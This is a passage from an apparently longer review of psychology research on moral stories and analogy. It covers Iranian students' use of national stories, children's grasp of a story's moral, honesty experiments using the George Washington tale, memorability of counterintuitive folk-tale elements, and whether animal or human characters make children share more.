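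The link between comments and choices does not show that the comparison came before the choice. Participants wrote their comments after choosing, and people who have just decided against a sacrifice have a motive to find a relevant difference. Those who read a structurally changed version also had a structural difference to report and less reason to choose sacrifice, so reporting a difference and rejecting sacrifice would tend to go together even if nobody had used the story to decide. Comparing the comments and choices within each version would remove this second problem, but Dehghani's percentages combine the versions.

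For the wrestler story, the evidence about people who declined the sacrifice is also weaker than the percentages suggest. Dehghani and colleagues report that 20 of them mentioned structural differences and two mentioned surface differences. The tables imply that about 90 Iranians wanted the champion to win and that only about half of those named Pourya Vali, so the claim that they mostly chose by reference to his story is too strong. That claim fits the war and farmer stories better, because most people who declined the sacrifice in those stories named the hero.

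The experiments provide fairly strong evidence that Iranian students can readily connect new dilemmas with familiar national stories, even when some details differ, and that they often notice when a difference undermines the lesson. The evidence that these comparisons changed the students' judgements is weaker, and the best of it comes from the farmer story.

A better experiment could use people who do not know the stories. Researchers could randomly assign some to learn the farmer story and others to learn an unrelated one, then give everyone the bus dilemma weeks later, without a hint. Both groups would face the same options, so any difference in their choices would come from the story. If the farmer story increased sacrifice more in the surface version than in the structural version, analogy would be a much more convincing explanation. This test would miss the effects of growing up with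 a story, but it would separate the story's effect from everything else that comes with being Iranian.

### Later research on stories and sacred values

*Analogy and moral decision making* (Dehghani, Gentner and colleagues, 2009) also reported two experiments with Iranians and Americans and reached the same conclusion as the conference paper. It is not independent confirmation, because Dehghani describes both papers as preliminary publications of the work in his dissertation.

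He later joined a brain-imaging study of stories about sacred values, termed "protected values" in the paper. Kaplan, Gimbel and colleagues (2017), in *Processing Narratives Concerning Protected Values*, scanned 78 American, Chinese and Iranian participants while they read real-life stories from a collection of over 20 million weblogs. According to Perkins (2016), in *Belief in core values triggers a ‘default-mode network’ in the brain*, a University of Southern California account, the researchers narrowed the collection to 40 stories. Each described a crisis such as cheating on a spouse, having an abortion, crossing a picket line or getting into a fight. Participants read the stories in their own language and answered questions about them in the scanner.

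Reading the stories engaged regions towards the front and back of the brain's midline, and where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Kaplan and colleagues found more activity in these regions when participants thought the storyteller was appealing to a protected value. The regions belong to the default-mode network, which researchers first noticed because it is active when nothing external holds a person's attention. Perkins reports that the effect was, on average, strongest among Iranians and weakest among Chinese participants. In an abstract, Gimbel, Kaplan and colleagues describe a similar result in 30 Americans, whose sacred values they had recorded before the scans.

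The imaging study gives some support to the idea that people process a story differently when they see a sacred value in it, and that the strength of this response varies between cultures. It does not test the explanation by analogy, because the blog posts were unfamiliar accounts by strangers, not stories that a whole culture retells, and the study mainly compared stories that seemed to appeal to a protected value with stories that did not. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the extra activity may occur because readers search intensively and repeatedly for what they need to make sense of the story. If readers were searching their memories for similar stories, this would be relevant to retrieval, but activity in these regions does not show what they were looking for.

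## Whether children find the moral, and whether it makes them honest

The Iranian students had known the farmer's story for about a decade, so their skill in comparing it with a new dilemma may have taken years to develop. A child who has just heard a story might take something different from it. Adults who tell children moral stories usually hope the children will understand the lesson and behave better for it. Researchers have mostly tested understanding and behavior separately.

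### The dispute over stories in moral education

In 1981 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that people can understand the virtues only through the stories of their own society. Children who hear no stories, he wrote, become "anxious stutterers" in their actions as well as their speech. Dehghani, who reviews the dispute, places Paul Vitz and William Kilpatrick on MacIntyre's side. Vitz (1990) used the psychologist Jerome Bruner's distinction between propositional thinking, which uses arguments and abstract rules, and narrative thinking, which is about particular people and situations. Vitz argued that moral understanding is mostly narrative, so abstract examples are a poor way to teach it. Kilpatrick argued that stories give children a common stock of examples, and that their drama lets children rehearse moral decisions before they have to make them.

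Vitz was arguing against the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described moral growth as learning to reason more abstractly. Kohlberg's theory has six stages. In the first, a child thinks mainly about punishment; in the second, about personal gain; and in the third, about other people's approval. The highest stages involve principles that Kohlberg believed were valid in every culture. In this theory, a story can give children something to reason about, but knowing their own culture's stories has no special importance.

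MacIntyre's claim is about what makes virtues intelligible, so an experiment on schoolchildren could not easily refute it. Kilpatrick's claim about rehearsal is easier to test, because a child can hardly rehearse the right decision without understanding roughly what the story is about. In *Does Reading Moral Stories Build Character?*, the psychologist Narvaez (2002) challenged the assumption that children become morally literate by reading or hearing moral stories. She argued that readers take different things from the same text because they differ in reading skill, background knowledge and moral understanding.

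### Matching stories by their lesson

Narvaez's doubts rest partly on an experiment reported in *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children* (Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues, 1999). The participants were 50 third graders (average age eight and a half), 54 fifth graders (nearly eleven) and 28 university students (nearly 28). Participants read four stories, which the children also heard on tape, and then looked for the same lesson in other stories and in a list of messages.

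In one of the stories, Kim's family is moving from Detroit to Minneapolis with very little money. Her father sends her to pay for petrol, and the cashier, distracted by a crash, gives her $5.15 in change when she should have had $1.15. Kim thinks about sweets and a doll, remembers what her parents have told her about self-control and honesty, and returns the extra money. Participants then chose which of four short stories had the message closest to Kim's:

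- Dawn stops for petrol on a long drive and learns that the next station is closed (same setting).
- Kim's family arrives at her uncle's house and has dinner (same characters).
- Theresa's father sends her to pay a restaurant bill and tells her to count the change (same actions).
- Rhonda finds chocolate bars left over from a delivery to a poor family, and takes them to the family when she could have kept them (same theme).

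Rhonda's story is the right answer. Participants also chose two messages from a list of seven or eight that included two the researchers counted as correct.

| Original story | Chose the right story: third grade | Fifth grade | Adults | Chose both right messages: third grade | Fifth grade | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim (honesty with strangers) | 14% | 59% | 100% | 22% | 59% | 93% |
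| Jed (doing one's duty) | 18% | 40% | 75% | 14% | 47% | 93% |
| Malcolm (not lying for a friend) | 10% | 48% | 93% | 10% | 28% | 64% |
| California (perseverance for others) | 2% | 35% | 96% | 26% | 61% | 54% |
| Average | 11% | 45% | 91% | 18% | 49% | 76% |

The third graders did much worse than guessing, which would have produced the right story 25 per cent of the time. They chose the story with the same actions more often than any other, so they were not simply confused. Fifth graders made this mistake less often, and adults less often still. But when fifth graders rated how well each story matched, they gave the same-action stories an average of 3.5 out of 5 and the right ones about 3.3. Dehghani describes the same-action story as the most attractive choice at every age, but for adults this was true only among the wrong answers.

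The third graders did better with the messages, where guessing would have produced both right answers only 4 or 5 per cent of the time. The contrast is sharpest for "California", in which a girl holds a corral gate shut through a stormy night to save her community's cattle. About three-quarters of the third graders chose at least one of the right messages, when about half would have done so by guessing, but only one of the 50 chose the right story. Some of these children could apparently recognise a lesson in words but not in a story about different events, which is the harder task and the one moral transfer requires.

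The difference between the grades remained when Narvaez and colleagues took account of the children's standardised reading scores and their answers to factual questions about the stories. They concluded that finding a moral theme requires something beyond general reading ability, and suspected that it was moral development. In support, they noted that younger participants were more attracted to messages that reflected Kohlberg's early stages, such as "You might get caught if you keep money that isn't yours." But they did not measure the children's moral reasoning or give them a matching task with non-moral themes, so the results do not show whether the third graders lacked moral understanding in particular or had trouble finding the theme of any story.

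The scores also depended on the other answer choices. In an earlier study, Narvaez and colleagues found that fifth graders were quite good at choosing the theme when the other choices were plainly wrong, such as a warning never to trust a monkey or a rabbit. Adults also did not always agree with the researchers about which messages were right. For "California", fewer adults than fifth graders chose both of the right messages.

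Narvaez and colleagues wrote these stories themselves, avoiding Aesop's fables because they thought the fables mostly taught prudence. Children also have this difficulty with traditional stories. Among the earlier studies Narvaez and colleagues review, Goldman, Reyes and Varnhagen (1984) found that children generally could not draw a lesson from a fable until they were about ten, and that younger children gave lessons tied to the particular story. Johnson and Goldman (1987) asked children to group Bible stories by the rule of conduct in each, but younger children tended to group them by actions and objects.

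### The relational shift

Dehghani explains these results differently, using the *relational shift* that Gentner and Rattermann described in 1991. In their account, children at first attend mainly to likeness between objects and their features, and attend more to relations as they learn more about a subject. If Dehghani is right, the third graders' trouble with Kim's story has little to do with morality, and the same thing happens with physical objects and puzzles. He adds that a child who misses the moral on first hearing may understand it after many retellings and with a better grasp of the relations involved. A story that a child misunderstands at eight could therefore still be useful to them at 18. This would fit the Iranian students' familiarity with the farmer, but Dehghani has no data that follow children over time.

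Object matching does not fully explain the third graders' most common mistake. If they had been matching objects, they should have preferred the story about Kim's own family at her uncle's house. Instead, they preferred a story with different characters, in which a father gives his daughter money, sends her to pay and expects change. These events involve relations, but the story lacks the connected ones that make Kim's choice a moral one, namely the temptation, her reason for resisting it and what she does as a result. The third graders may have moved beyond matching characters without yet being able to match a whole pattern of motive and action.

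Dehghani's and Narvaez's accounts also overlap, since Narvaez and colleagues suggest that superficial details distract children. But a general shift towards relations predicts some results that an account based on moral development does not. Children should make the same kind of mistake with stories that have no moral content. Young children should do well when they know the relevant relations, whatever their stage of moral reasoning. And a little help in noticing what connects the events should improve children's performance at once, whereas no one expects them to move up one of Kohlberg's stages that quickly.

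*Explaining the moral of the story* (Walker and Lombrozo, 2017) describes a study of non-moral stories by Brown, Kane and Echols (1986). Three- to five-year-olds heard about a genie who had to move jewels into his lamp and a farmer who had to move cherries into his truck. Both characters could do this by rolling the objects through a hollow tube. Children were best at carrying the solution from one story to another when they had stated the character's goal, the problem and the solution, whether or not the experimenter had specifically prompted them to. Even preschoolers can therefore use an analogy between stories if they have the relevant structure in mind.

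### Asking children why

Walker and Lombrozo then tested whether a small prompt would help five- and six-year-olds with moral lessons. They hypothesized that explaining an event makes a child look for a general principle behind it. In the first of their two studies, an experimenter read one of four illustrated storybooks to each of 48 children. In "Tall People", for example, a visitor called Jocko comes to a village where people laugh at him because he is short, but they later decide to play with him and everyone has a good time.

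The experimenter asked one question in the middle of the story and one at the end, and gave no feedback. Half the children had to explain an event ("why was Jocko sad?") and half only had to report it ("was Jocko sad?"). The children then answered memory questions, said what the most important thing in the story was, and chose between pairs of short stories and between two statements of what the story taught.

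Children who had explained events chose or stated the lesson on an average of 2.7 of the four measures, compared with 1.8 for those who had only reported them. They did better at choosing the lesson over a fact about the plot, and at recognising it in a new story when neither option resembled the original. When one option shared the original's characters and activity and the other shared only its lesson, both groups performed at chance. Half of the children who had explained events stated the lesson in their own words, compared with 33 per cent of the others. Walker and Lombrozo report this difference as significant, but with at most 24 children in each group, it could easily be due to chance.

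Their second study had 96 children, again aged five and six, and added a group who heard the moral directly. At the points where other children answered questions, the experimenter told this group why Jocko was sad and that it is fine to be friends with people who are different. All the children were also told what a "lesson" is, which removed some doubt about what the questions meant. Half the children in each group heard "Tall People" and half heard "The Queen's Painting". Finally, the experimenter described a problem as if it were real, using a different one for each story. In "The Queen's Painting", families combine their favourite colours to make a better picture. After that story, she said that she and her brother each had a dollar to buy flowers for their mother, and that a small bunch cost one dollar and a big bunch two. Children who suggested putting the money together were counted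 as applying the lesson.

| Measure in the second study | Explained events | Heard the moral | Reported events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Preferred a story with the same lesson to one with the same characters and activity | about 69% | about 38% | about 41% |
| Stated the lesson in their own words | 41% | 34% | 13% |
| Applied the lesson to the real-life problem | 84% | 72% | 63% |

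The second row is calculated from the statistical tests that Walker and Lombrozo report. It shows the most impressive result, because these children were two or three years younger than the third graders who wrongly chose the same-action story. The comparison is only rough, since Walker and Lombrozo used shorter, simpler stories with pictures and gave children two options, while Narvaez and colleagues gave them four.

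Explaining did not improve children's memory for the story, so it probably did more than make them pay attention. Only 29 per cent of the explanations in the first study, and 9 per cent of those given at the end of the story in the second, mentioned anything close to the lesson. Walker and Lombrozo suggest that looking for an explanation makes children favour a broad, simple account of the events, in which Jocko is sad because the others leave him out for being different, and his height is a detail. Children who heard the moral scored lower overall than those who explained, much as Gick and Holyoak found that stating a principle did little to help people use the fortress story. But on the real-life problem, their scores did not differ reliably from those of either other group.

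These results support Dehghani's explanation more than the idea that young children lack the moral development to find a theme. Two "why" questions could hardly have changed a child's general level of moral reasoning, but they could have drawn attention to relations the child already understood. However, children learned only to find the lesson of the story in front of them, and such prompts may not teach them to look for lessons in other stories. Walker and Lombrozo mention a 14-lesson programme by Williams and colleagues, after which second and third graders still could not apply a theme to real life or find themes the programme had not covered.

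The real-life problem is weaker evidence of moral transfer than it appears from the percentages. Children could have thought of putting two dollars together to buy a bigger bunch of flowers without hearing a story about paint. Across the two storybooks, 63 per cent of the children who only reported events gave an answer that fitted the lesson, but without a group that heard no story, it is unclear how many would have done so anyway. The experimenter also presented the problem only minutes after the reading, so children did not have to remember the story for long. They were also saying what someone else should do, and did not have to give up anything themselves.

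### Washington, Pinocchio and the boy who cried wolf

To test whether a story changes how children behave, researchers have to give them a reason to ignore its lesson. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) used a guessing game that psychologists often use to study lying. They tested 268 children aged three to seven in two Canadian cities. Each child sat facing away from a table and identified toys by their sounds, such as a quacking duck. The experimenter then put out a toy with an unrelated sound, music from a greeting card, and said she had to fetch a storybook from her car. She told the child not to peek and left for a minute while hidden cameras recorded what happened.

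About three-quarters of the children peeked, from 88 per cent of the three-year-olds to 68 per cent of the seven-year-olds. When the experimenter returned, she covered the toy, read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked. The story came too late to affect whether children peeked, so the researchers could measure only whether those who had peeked admitted it.

Children heard one of four stories. In "Pinocchio", the puppet's nose grows when he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the boy lies so often that nobody believes him when a real wolf comes, and the wolf eats him and his sheep. In the apocryphal tale of George Washington and the cherry tree, George admits to his father that he cut down the tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth. The control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", whose moral is not about honesty.

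Lee and colleagues expected all three stories about honesty to work, but only the one about Washington did. The odds that a child who had peeked would confess were about three times as high after this story as after the control story. Odds exaggerate differences between common outcomes, and Lee and colleagues put the reduction in lying at about 18 per cent, which they call modest. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the confession rates as 50 per cent after the Washington story and around 30 per cent after the control. The effect did not depend on age. Neither Pinocchio nor the boy who cried wolf made a significant difference, even among older children, whom the researchers had expected to take the boy's death more seriously.

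Lee and colleagues suspected that the Washington story worked because it showed honesty leading to something good, while the other two showed lying leading to something bad. In a second experiment, they read 60 more children a version in which George denies cutting down the tree, and his father finds out, takes away his axe and says how disappointed he is. The children who heard this version did not confess significantly more often than the control group.

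This suggests that the praise for honesty was important, but the experiment had two weaknesses. Lee and colleagues compared the new children with groups from the first experiment, so they had not randomly assigned children to the two endings. They also compared each Washington story with the control story, but did not report a direct comparison between the two endings. The difference between two endings could be due to chance even when only one has a significant effect.

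The experimenter's instructions also differed between the groups. Before asking about the toy, she told children who had heard the original Washington story that she wanted them to be like George Washington and tell the truth. She told the other groups *not* to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf. The children's behaviour may have depended on having someone to imitate as much as on the story's ending. In the new version of the Washington story, George lies to his father. The paper reports no change to the instructions for this version, so the experimenter may still have presented him as a model of truthfulness.

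### Replications since 2014

The Chinese experiment by Sai and colleagues avoids several of these problems. They tested 108 kindergarten children, mostly aged five, all of whom peeked. They randomly assigned each child one of three stories about Chinese historical figures, adapted from traditional ones. Guo Moruo admits to picking flowers, and his uncle praises his honesty. Sima Guang falsely tells his father that he found a way to peel walnuts, and his father punishes him. Zu Ti gets up early to practise with his sword, which has nothing to do with honesty. The researchers don't mention telling the children to be like any of the characters.

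Of the 36 children in each group, 13 (36%) confessed after the story of Guo Moruo, five (14%) after that of Sima Guang and three (8%) after that of Zu Ti. The Guo Moruo story, in which honesty is praised, did significantly better than both the control story and the story of the punished lie. The groups were small and the effect size is very uncertain, but this is better evidence than the original experiment that a story can make children more honest without an explicit request to imitate its hero.

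In a second study, the experimenter told children that she would be happy if they told the truth. Five of the 35 children who had peeked confessed when she said only this, compared with 13 of 35 when she told them the story of Guo Moruo first. The story must have done more than inform children that the adult wanted honesty, unless the extra listening time made the difference. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that it might have, since the children who heard no story had nothing else to listen to.

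Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren aged seven to eleven, using the same Washington, wolf and tortoise stories as Lee and colleagues and much the same instructions. They report honest behaviour in 79 per cent of children after the Washington story, compared with 43 per cent after the control story. The improvement was significant among children aged seven to ten but not among eleven-year-olds. However, they counted as honest the children who had not peeked and truthfully said so. Those children heard the story after the opportunity to peek, so it could not have made them resist temptation. The paper also gives the control group's rate as 43 per cent in one comparison and 28 per cent in another, without explaining the difference. The results agree with those of Sai and colleagues but add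 little support for them.

Results elsewhere are mixed. According to Sai and colleagues, two further Canadian studies found that stories of rewarded honesty made children more truthful about other people's misdeeds. Butean and colleagues found no effect among Romanian children aged three to six, with stories of either rewarded honesty or punished lying. In Singapore, Ding and colleagues found an effect at ages three to four but not at five to six, perhaps because many children in the comparison group confessed anyway. Another study found that stories of rewarded honesty worked only when the experimenter encouraged children to be like the protagonist. Sai and colleagues suggest that some stories may have failed because their characters were animals or imaginary princes, but this is not settled.

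### Analogy or a rewarded example

The Washington result is easy to describe as an analogy. George corresponds to the child, the tree to the toy, and the father to the experimenter. Both children have done something wrong, and an adult is about to find out whether they will admit it. George's confession earns him praise, so the candidate inference is that the child's will too.

Social learning theory, which the psychologist Albert Bandura developed and Sai and colleagues favour, offers a simpler explanation. People learn by watching what others do and what happens to them, and a character in a story can be one of those others. The child hears that someone confessed and that it went well, and does the same. The child must still see that confessing is possible in their own situation, but need not work out how the parts of the two situations correspond.

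Neither analogy nor learning from someone else's punishment easily explains why the stories about punished lying failed to make children more honest. A child who mapped the new Washington ending onto the guessing game should have concluded that the experimenter would discover a lie and punish it. The child might have rejected this conclusion, since there was no felled tree to give the secret away and the cameras were hidden. But learning from someone else's punishment should also have discouraged lying. Sai and colleagues suggest that children may still have feared trouble for peeking. A story in which a guilty child confesses and is praised offers reassurance about that, unlike one in which a liar suffers.

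The experiments also avoided most of what makes analogy difficult. Children heard the story immediately before the question, so they did not have to retrieve it from memory. In the Canadian study, the experimenter named the person to imitate and the behaviour to copy, which is much more help than the one-sentence hint in the fortress experiments. The story and the game had the same main events, the kind of similarity third graders notice most readily. Children as young as three responded to Washington's example, although eight-year-olds had great trouble matching stories that shared only a lesson.

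A rewarded example is therefore enough to explain the honesty results, but those results do not rule out analogy. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by keeping the praise and changing the honest act. Kim's story would be suitable, because her father praises her for returning money she received by mistake, and she has no misdeed to confess. If children who had peeked confessed as often after hearing about Kim as after hearing about Washington, any attractive example of honesty would be enough. If they confessed much more often after Washington's story, the match between his situation and theirs would matter, and analogy would become a more plausible explanation.

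## Talking animals and magical events: what is remembered and what is applied

A five-year-old could picture everything in George Washington's story happening in an ordinary garden, but many traditional stories are stranger. Foxes flatter crows, frogs turn into princes, and a wolf swallows a grandmother who later climbs out alive. Dehghani and colleagues value stories partly because they cover situations that seldom come up, but talking animals and magical events never come up at all. Strange events may be easier to remember, but that would help only if people could also connect them with ordinary life, which the strangeness might make harder. Researchers have mostly studied memory for strange material in adults and the use of strange stories' lessons in young children, so the two sets of findings are hard to combine.

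### Breaking one or two expectations

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer proposed an explanation for why ghosts, spirits and talking animals appear in so many cultures. People sort the world into basic categories such as persons, animals, plants and objects, and they automatically expect certain things of each. They expect an animal, for example, to grow, get thirsty and die. A concept is *counterintuitive* if it breaks such an expectation, and *minimally counterintuitive* if it breaks only one or two. A ghost can walk through walls, but it still sees, remembers and holds grudges, so a listener can predict most of what it will do. In Boyer's view, people remember minimally counterintuitive concepts better than ordinary ones, which don't catch their attention, and better than concepts that break so many expectations that they make little sense.

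A thirsty door counts because it breaks a basic expectation about objects, but a house made of gingerbread does not count because it is merely odd.

*Memory and Mystery* (Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues, 2006) reviews the early evidence, most of which supported Boyer. Barrett and Nyhof (2001) asked people to pass stories along a chain, and after three retellings more of the counterintuitive and bizarre items had survived than of the ordinary ones. Boyer and Ramble (2001) found that people in the United States, France, Gabon and Nepal recalled concepts with many violations less well than concepts with few. The oldest result, from Frederic Bartlett (1932), was evidence against Boyer. When British students retold a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts", the ghosts gradually dropped out of it.

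### Cinderella and the Donkey Lettuce

Popular stories contain few counterintuitive ideas, even though such ideas seem easy to remember. "Little Red Riding Hood" has only two, the talking wolf and the escape from its belly. Norenzayan and colleagues suggested that people remember a whole story best when it mixes a few impossible things with many ordinary ones.

They first tested this with lists of phrases. Ninety-four American students studied 18 two-word phrases, some ordinary ("closing door") and some counterintuitive ("thirsty door"). Each group's list had none, five, nine or 13 counterintuitive phrases. A week later, 82 of the students took a surprise memory test. Those whose list had five counterintuitive phrases recalled more than the other three groups combined, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The paper reports a p-value of .05, while its test statistic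 corresponds to about .06.

After a week, students recalled about 28 per cent of the ordinary material and 22 per cent of the counterintuitive material, so the counterintuitive phrases were not themselves easier to remember. The group with five counterintuitive phrases also did somewhat better when the researchers counted only the ordinary ones, although this difference was weaker still (p = .07). If the effect is real, a few counterintuitive phrases help people remember the ordinary material around them. That would help a moral story, because its lesson usually depends on ordinary events such as a promise or a lie.

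The second study used the folk tales collected by the Brothers Grimm. Norenzayan and colleagues measured how well known each of the 200 tales was by searching Google for its German and English titles together with the word "Grimm". "Cinderella" had 34,430 hits and "The Ditmarsh Tale of Lies" had 12. The researchers chose 21 popular tales and 21 obscure ones of similar length, including "The Donkey Lettuce" and "Hefty Hans". Two raters who did not know the hypothesis then counted the counterintuitive elements in each tale. A talking mirror counted as one element, however often it spoke. The raters counted bizarre elements separately.

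The number of tales in each row below follows from the percentages in the paper.

| Counterintuitive elements (average of two raters) | Tales | Popular tales among them |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| 2 to 3 | 17 | 13 (76%) |
| More than 3 | 15 | 5 (33%) |

Popular and obscure tales had about the same number of bizarre elements, so strangeness in general does not explain the pattern. But the researchers had predicted only that a small number would be best. They settled on the range of two to three after seeing that most of the popular tales fell within it, so it was bound to fit those tales well. Search results from the 2000s also reflect much besides memory. For example, several of the popular tales, including "Snow White" and "Cinderella", had been made into famous films.

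In this study, 65 Canadian students read six Grimm tales each and rated how well they thought they would remember them. The study did not test their actual recall. On a seven-point scale, tales with two or three counterintuitive elements averaged 4.89 and the others 4.37. Familiarity may account for part of this gap, since people can expect to remember a tale they have known since childhood, such as "Cinderella". On average, 41 per cent of readers already knew a given popular tale, compared with 5 per cent for an obscure one.

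The students also rated whether each tale contained a moral lesson. The tales with two or three counterintuitive elements scored 4.59 and the others 4.43, a difference that could easily be chance. So even if Norenzayan and colleagues are right about memory, the stories that survive centuries of retelling may not be the ones that teach the most.

### Doubts about the memory advantage

Later experiments have given mixed results. *Counterintuitiveness in Folktales* describes two possible reasons: the advantage may exist only for whole narratives, or a concept may have to be part of a narrative before it becomes memorable. *Contextualizing counterintuitiveness* argues that how memorable a concept is depends on its context. A talking fox in a newspaper report might surprise a reader, but listeners expect one in a fable. Researchers also disagree about the best number of violations. Teaching slides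 from the Cultural Evolution Society list it as one to two in a 2009 paper by Barrett, Burdett and Porter, and two to three in work by Norenzayan and colleagues.

For young children, the advantage may even reverse. Russell (2023), in a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, cites work by Kotaman and Balcı in which children remembered the plot less well when the characters were human-like animals. In *Storybook Characters' Influence on Story Comprehension*, 108 four- and five-year-olds understood a story better when its characters were people rather than animals called by names such as "fox", although the children preferred the animals.

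Some evidence favours animal characters. Neuroscience News' *Animal Characters in Children’s Books Boost Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Atherton and colleagues with 107 British schoolchildren aged five to ten. The children read 20 stories about social blunders in a human version and an otherwise identical animal version, and understood the blunders better with animals. These children were mostly older, and the researchers were testing whether they could see what a character had got wrong, not whether they remembered the plot. The effect of animal characters on understanding evidently varies.

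### Keeping fantasy in quarantine

Psychologist Rebekah Richert and her colleagues studied whether preschoolers use what they learn from fantasy. In this kind of experiment, a child hears how a character solves a practical problem and then faces a similar problem in real life. Richert, Shawber and colleagues (2009) varied the characters, and Richert and Smith (2011) varied the setting. According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, such research found that children were more likely to apply the solution after realistic stories about real people than after stories with fictional characters or a space adventure.

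Richert and Smith called this *quarantining*. Children know that much of what happens in a fantasy is false in their own world, so they may be wary of learning from it. In its digest of the 2011 study, the British Psychological Society notes that four-year-olds can already tell fantasy characters from real ones, and that children also keep fantasy worlds apart from one another. In one experiment, three- to six-year-olds thought that Batman could touch Robin but not SpongeBob. Some caution is useful, since children may copy what they see in a fantasy, as the digest's writer did by diving head first off a sofa in imitation of Superman.

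Structure-mapping theory suggests a simpler explanation. A space adventure has little surface similarity to a problem on a nursery table, so the child may not think of the story when trying to solve the problem. Following the strange events may also take up attention that the child needs for the solution. Neither explanation requires the child to have a view about what is real.

Some findings fit quarantining poorly. The preschoolers who used the genie's method to help the farmer had learned it from a fantasy, although the farmer was also in a story, so they may not have had to apply anything outside fiction. Preschoolers watching videos have transferred solutions most often when a clip contained a moderate amount of fantasy, or when the fantasy came at a moment that mattered for solving the problem. Children also sometimes apply false information from stories to the real world. According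 to the University of Toronto's *When kids' books feature animals with human traits*, children who had read such books learned fewer facts about animals and were more likely to attribute human behaviour and feelings to real animals. Geerdts, Van de Walle and LoBue (2016), in *Learning about real animals from anthropomorphic media*, found no such harm to factual learning among 48 children aged three to five.

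A reminder seems to help here, as it did with the fortress story. In a University of California account of a later study that Richert worked on, Sherkat reports that preschoolers learned more from television characters when someone reminded them to think about what they had watched. This favours the simpler explanation, at least in part, because a reminder would do little for a child who had deliberately set a solution aside as make-believe.

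Quarantining also makes less sense for morals than for practical tricks, because the physics of the story's world affects whether a rope or a tube will work, but talking raccoons have no bearing on whether it is good to share. A child who understood this could ignore the talking and keep the lesson, as adult readers do when they connect the prejudice in Harry Potter to real prejudice.

### Little Raccoon and Little Rachel

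Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2018) tested whether a story about sharing leads young children to share. The participants were four- to six-year-olds in Canada, from fairly well-off families with links to a city university or science centre. One group heard *Little Raccoon Learns to Share*, a picture book in which a selfish raccoon learns to share with her animal friends. A second group heard the same story with people drawn in place of the animals, and a third heard a control book. Each child could give some stickers to another child before the reading and again after it.

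The University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin* reports that children who heard the human version of the story gave more stickers the second time, while those who heard the animal version gave fewer. Giving also fell after the control book, so the animal version probably failed to prevent a drop that would have happened anyway, rather than making children selfish.

Larsen and colleagues also asked the children whether the animals in such pictures had human characteristics, such as eating with utensils. Most thought they did not. Among children who heard the animal story, those who saw the animals as more human gave more after the reading. Larsen and colleagues suggested that the other children had not seen the animals as similar to themselves. In structure-mapping terms, those children may not have matched the raccoon to a child at all. But the researchers could not randomly assign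 children to see animals as human, and those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how readily they imagined others' feelings.

Russell and Cain, in *The Animals in Moral Tales*, tried to reproduce the result with 179 children aged three to seven at six rural English schools, mostly in poorer areas. They borrowed the Canadian pictures and added a comparison the original lacked. Two of their four books were about sharing and two were about being busy, with either animals or people as characters. The heroine's favourite word was "mine" in the sharing books and "busy" in the others. Each child chose ten stickers before the story and ten more afterwards, and could put some in an envelope for other children while the researcher looked away.

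| Book | Average given before | Average given after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, sharing | 1.84 | 2.30 | +0.45 |
| Animals, being busy | 1.64 | 2.11 | +0.48 |
| People, sharing | 2.41 | 3.39 | +0.98 |
| People, being busy | 2.11 | 2.33 | +0.22 |

The sharing story with people produced the largest rise in giving, as the Canadian result would predict, but Russell and Cain found no reliable effect of whether the characters were human or animal. Forty per cent of the children gave nothing after the story, and the rest gave widely varying amounts. The rise was about half a sticker greater after the human sharing book than after the animal one, with a margin of error, by a rough calculation from the published figures, of more than a sticker either way. The experiment therefore does not confirm that human characters work better, but it does not rule out an effect large enough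 that a parent might care about it.

The studies differ in other ways too. Russell and Cain had children retell the story before the second round of giving, which delayed the decision and may have weakened the story's influence. In their study, giving also rose after every book, including those about being busy. Russell and Cain suspect that individual attention, praise and free stickers had put the children in a good mood.

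Animal stories can sometimes affect how much children share. Yao and Enright (2018) randomly assigned 108 kindergarten children to hear about a character who shares and benefits, a character who is selfish and suffers, or something with no moral. Children shared more after either moral story than after the material with no moral, and they shared most after the story with the happy ending. Russell and Cain describe the participants as Chinese and the characters as human-like animals. They treat the result as a challenge to the idea that only human characters can influence children. The study does not show that animals work as well as people, because no group heard a human version.

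Ding and colleagues' honesty experiment in Singapore compared human and animal heroes in the same story. Children heard the Washington story with George as a boy, an elephant or a rat, or a version in which he never confesses. At three to four, the only ages at which the story had an effect, the rat's confession was significantly less effective than the boy's. The National University of Singapore's *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children’s honesty?* (2025) reports the significant difference for the rat, an animal the children disliked, and says only in general terms that elephants also did worse than people. The rat story may therefore have been less effective partly because children do not want to be like a rat. The boy, elephant and rat versions had the same plot, so a child who mapped the plot onto the guessing game should have drawn the same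 conclusion from each. The human hero's greater effect fits the explanation that children follow a rewarded example at least as well as it fits analogy.

*The Lion, the Witch, or the Schoolkid?* (Bos, 2021), an undergraduate thesis, offers some evidence on whether children have trouble with impossibility itself or with animals in particular. Bos read 41 five- and six-year-olds one of three stories: a realistic one, one with animals in human roles, or one about people in an impossible setting. Children tended to understand the moral less well in the animal story than in the other two. If that held up in a larger sample, it would count against quarantining, since the children had no comparable difficulty when people did impossible things. But only about 14 children heard each story, and Bos tested whether they understood the moral, not whether they applied it.

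### Remembering the lesson and acting on it

Russell and Cain's retelling task let them compare what each child remembered with what the child then did. Of the 171 children with usable recordings, 87 per cent mentioned the theme of their book at least once. Those who mentioned it more often did not give more stickers. Even among children who had heard about sharing, talking more about sharing did not predict generosity.

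In *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, Kruse, Faller and Read (2020) found a similar gap between what children remembered and what they applied. They personalised a story about sharing for preschoolers, using details such as the child's name. Children retold both the personalised and the ordinary sharing story in more detail than a control story, but the personalised book did not make them share more. Russell and Cain report that the sharing theme had no effect on giving either. A shared name is a very slight surface similarity, so a closer resemblance might still help.

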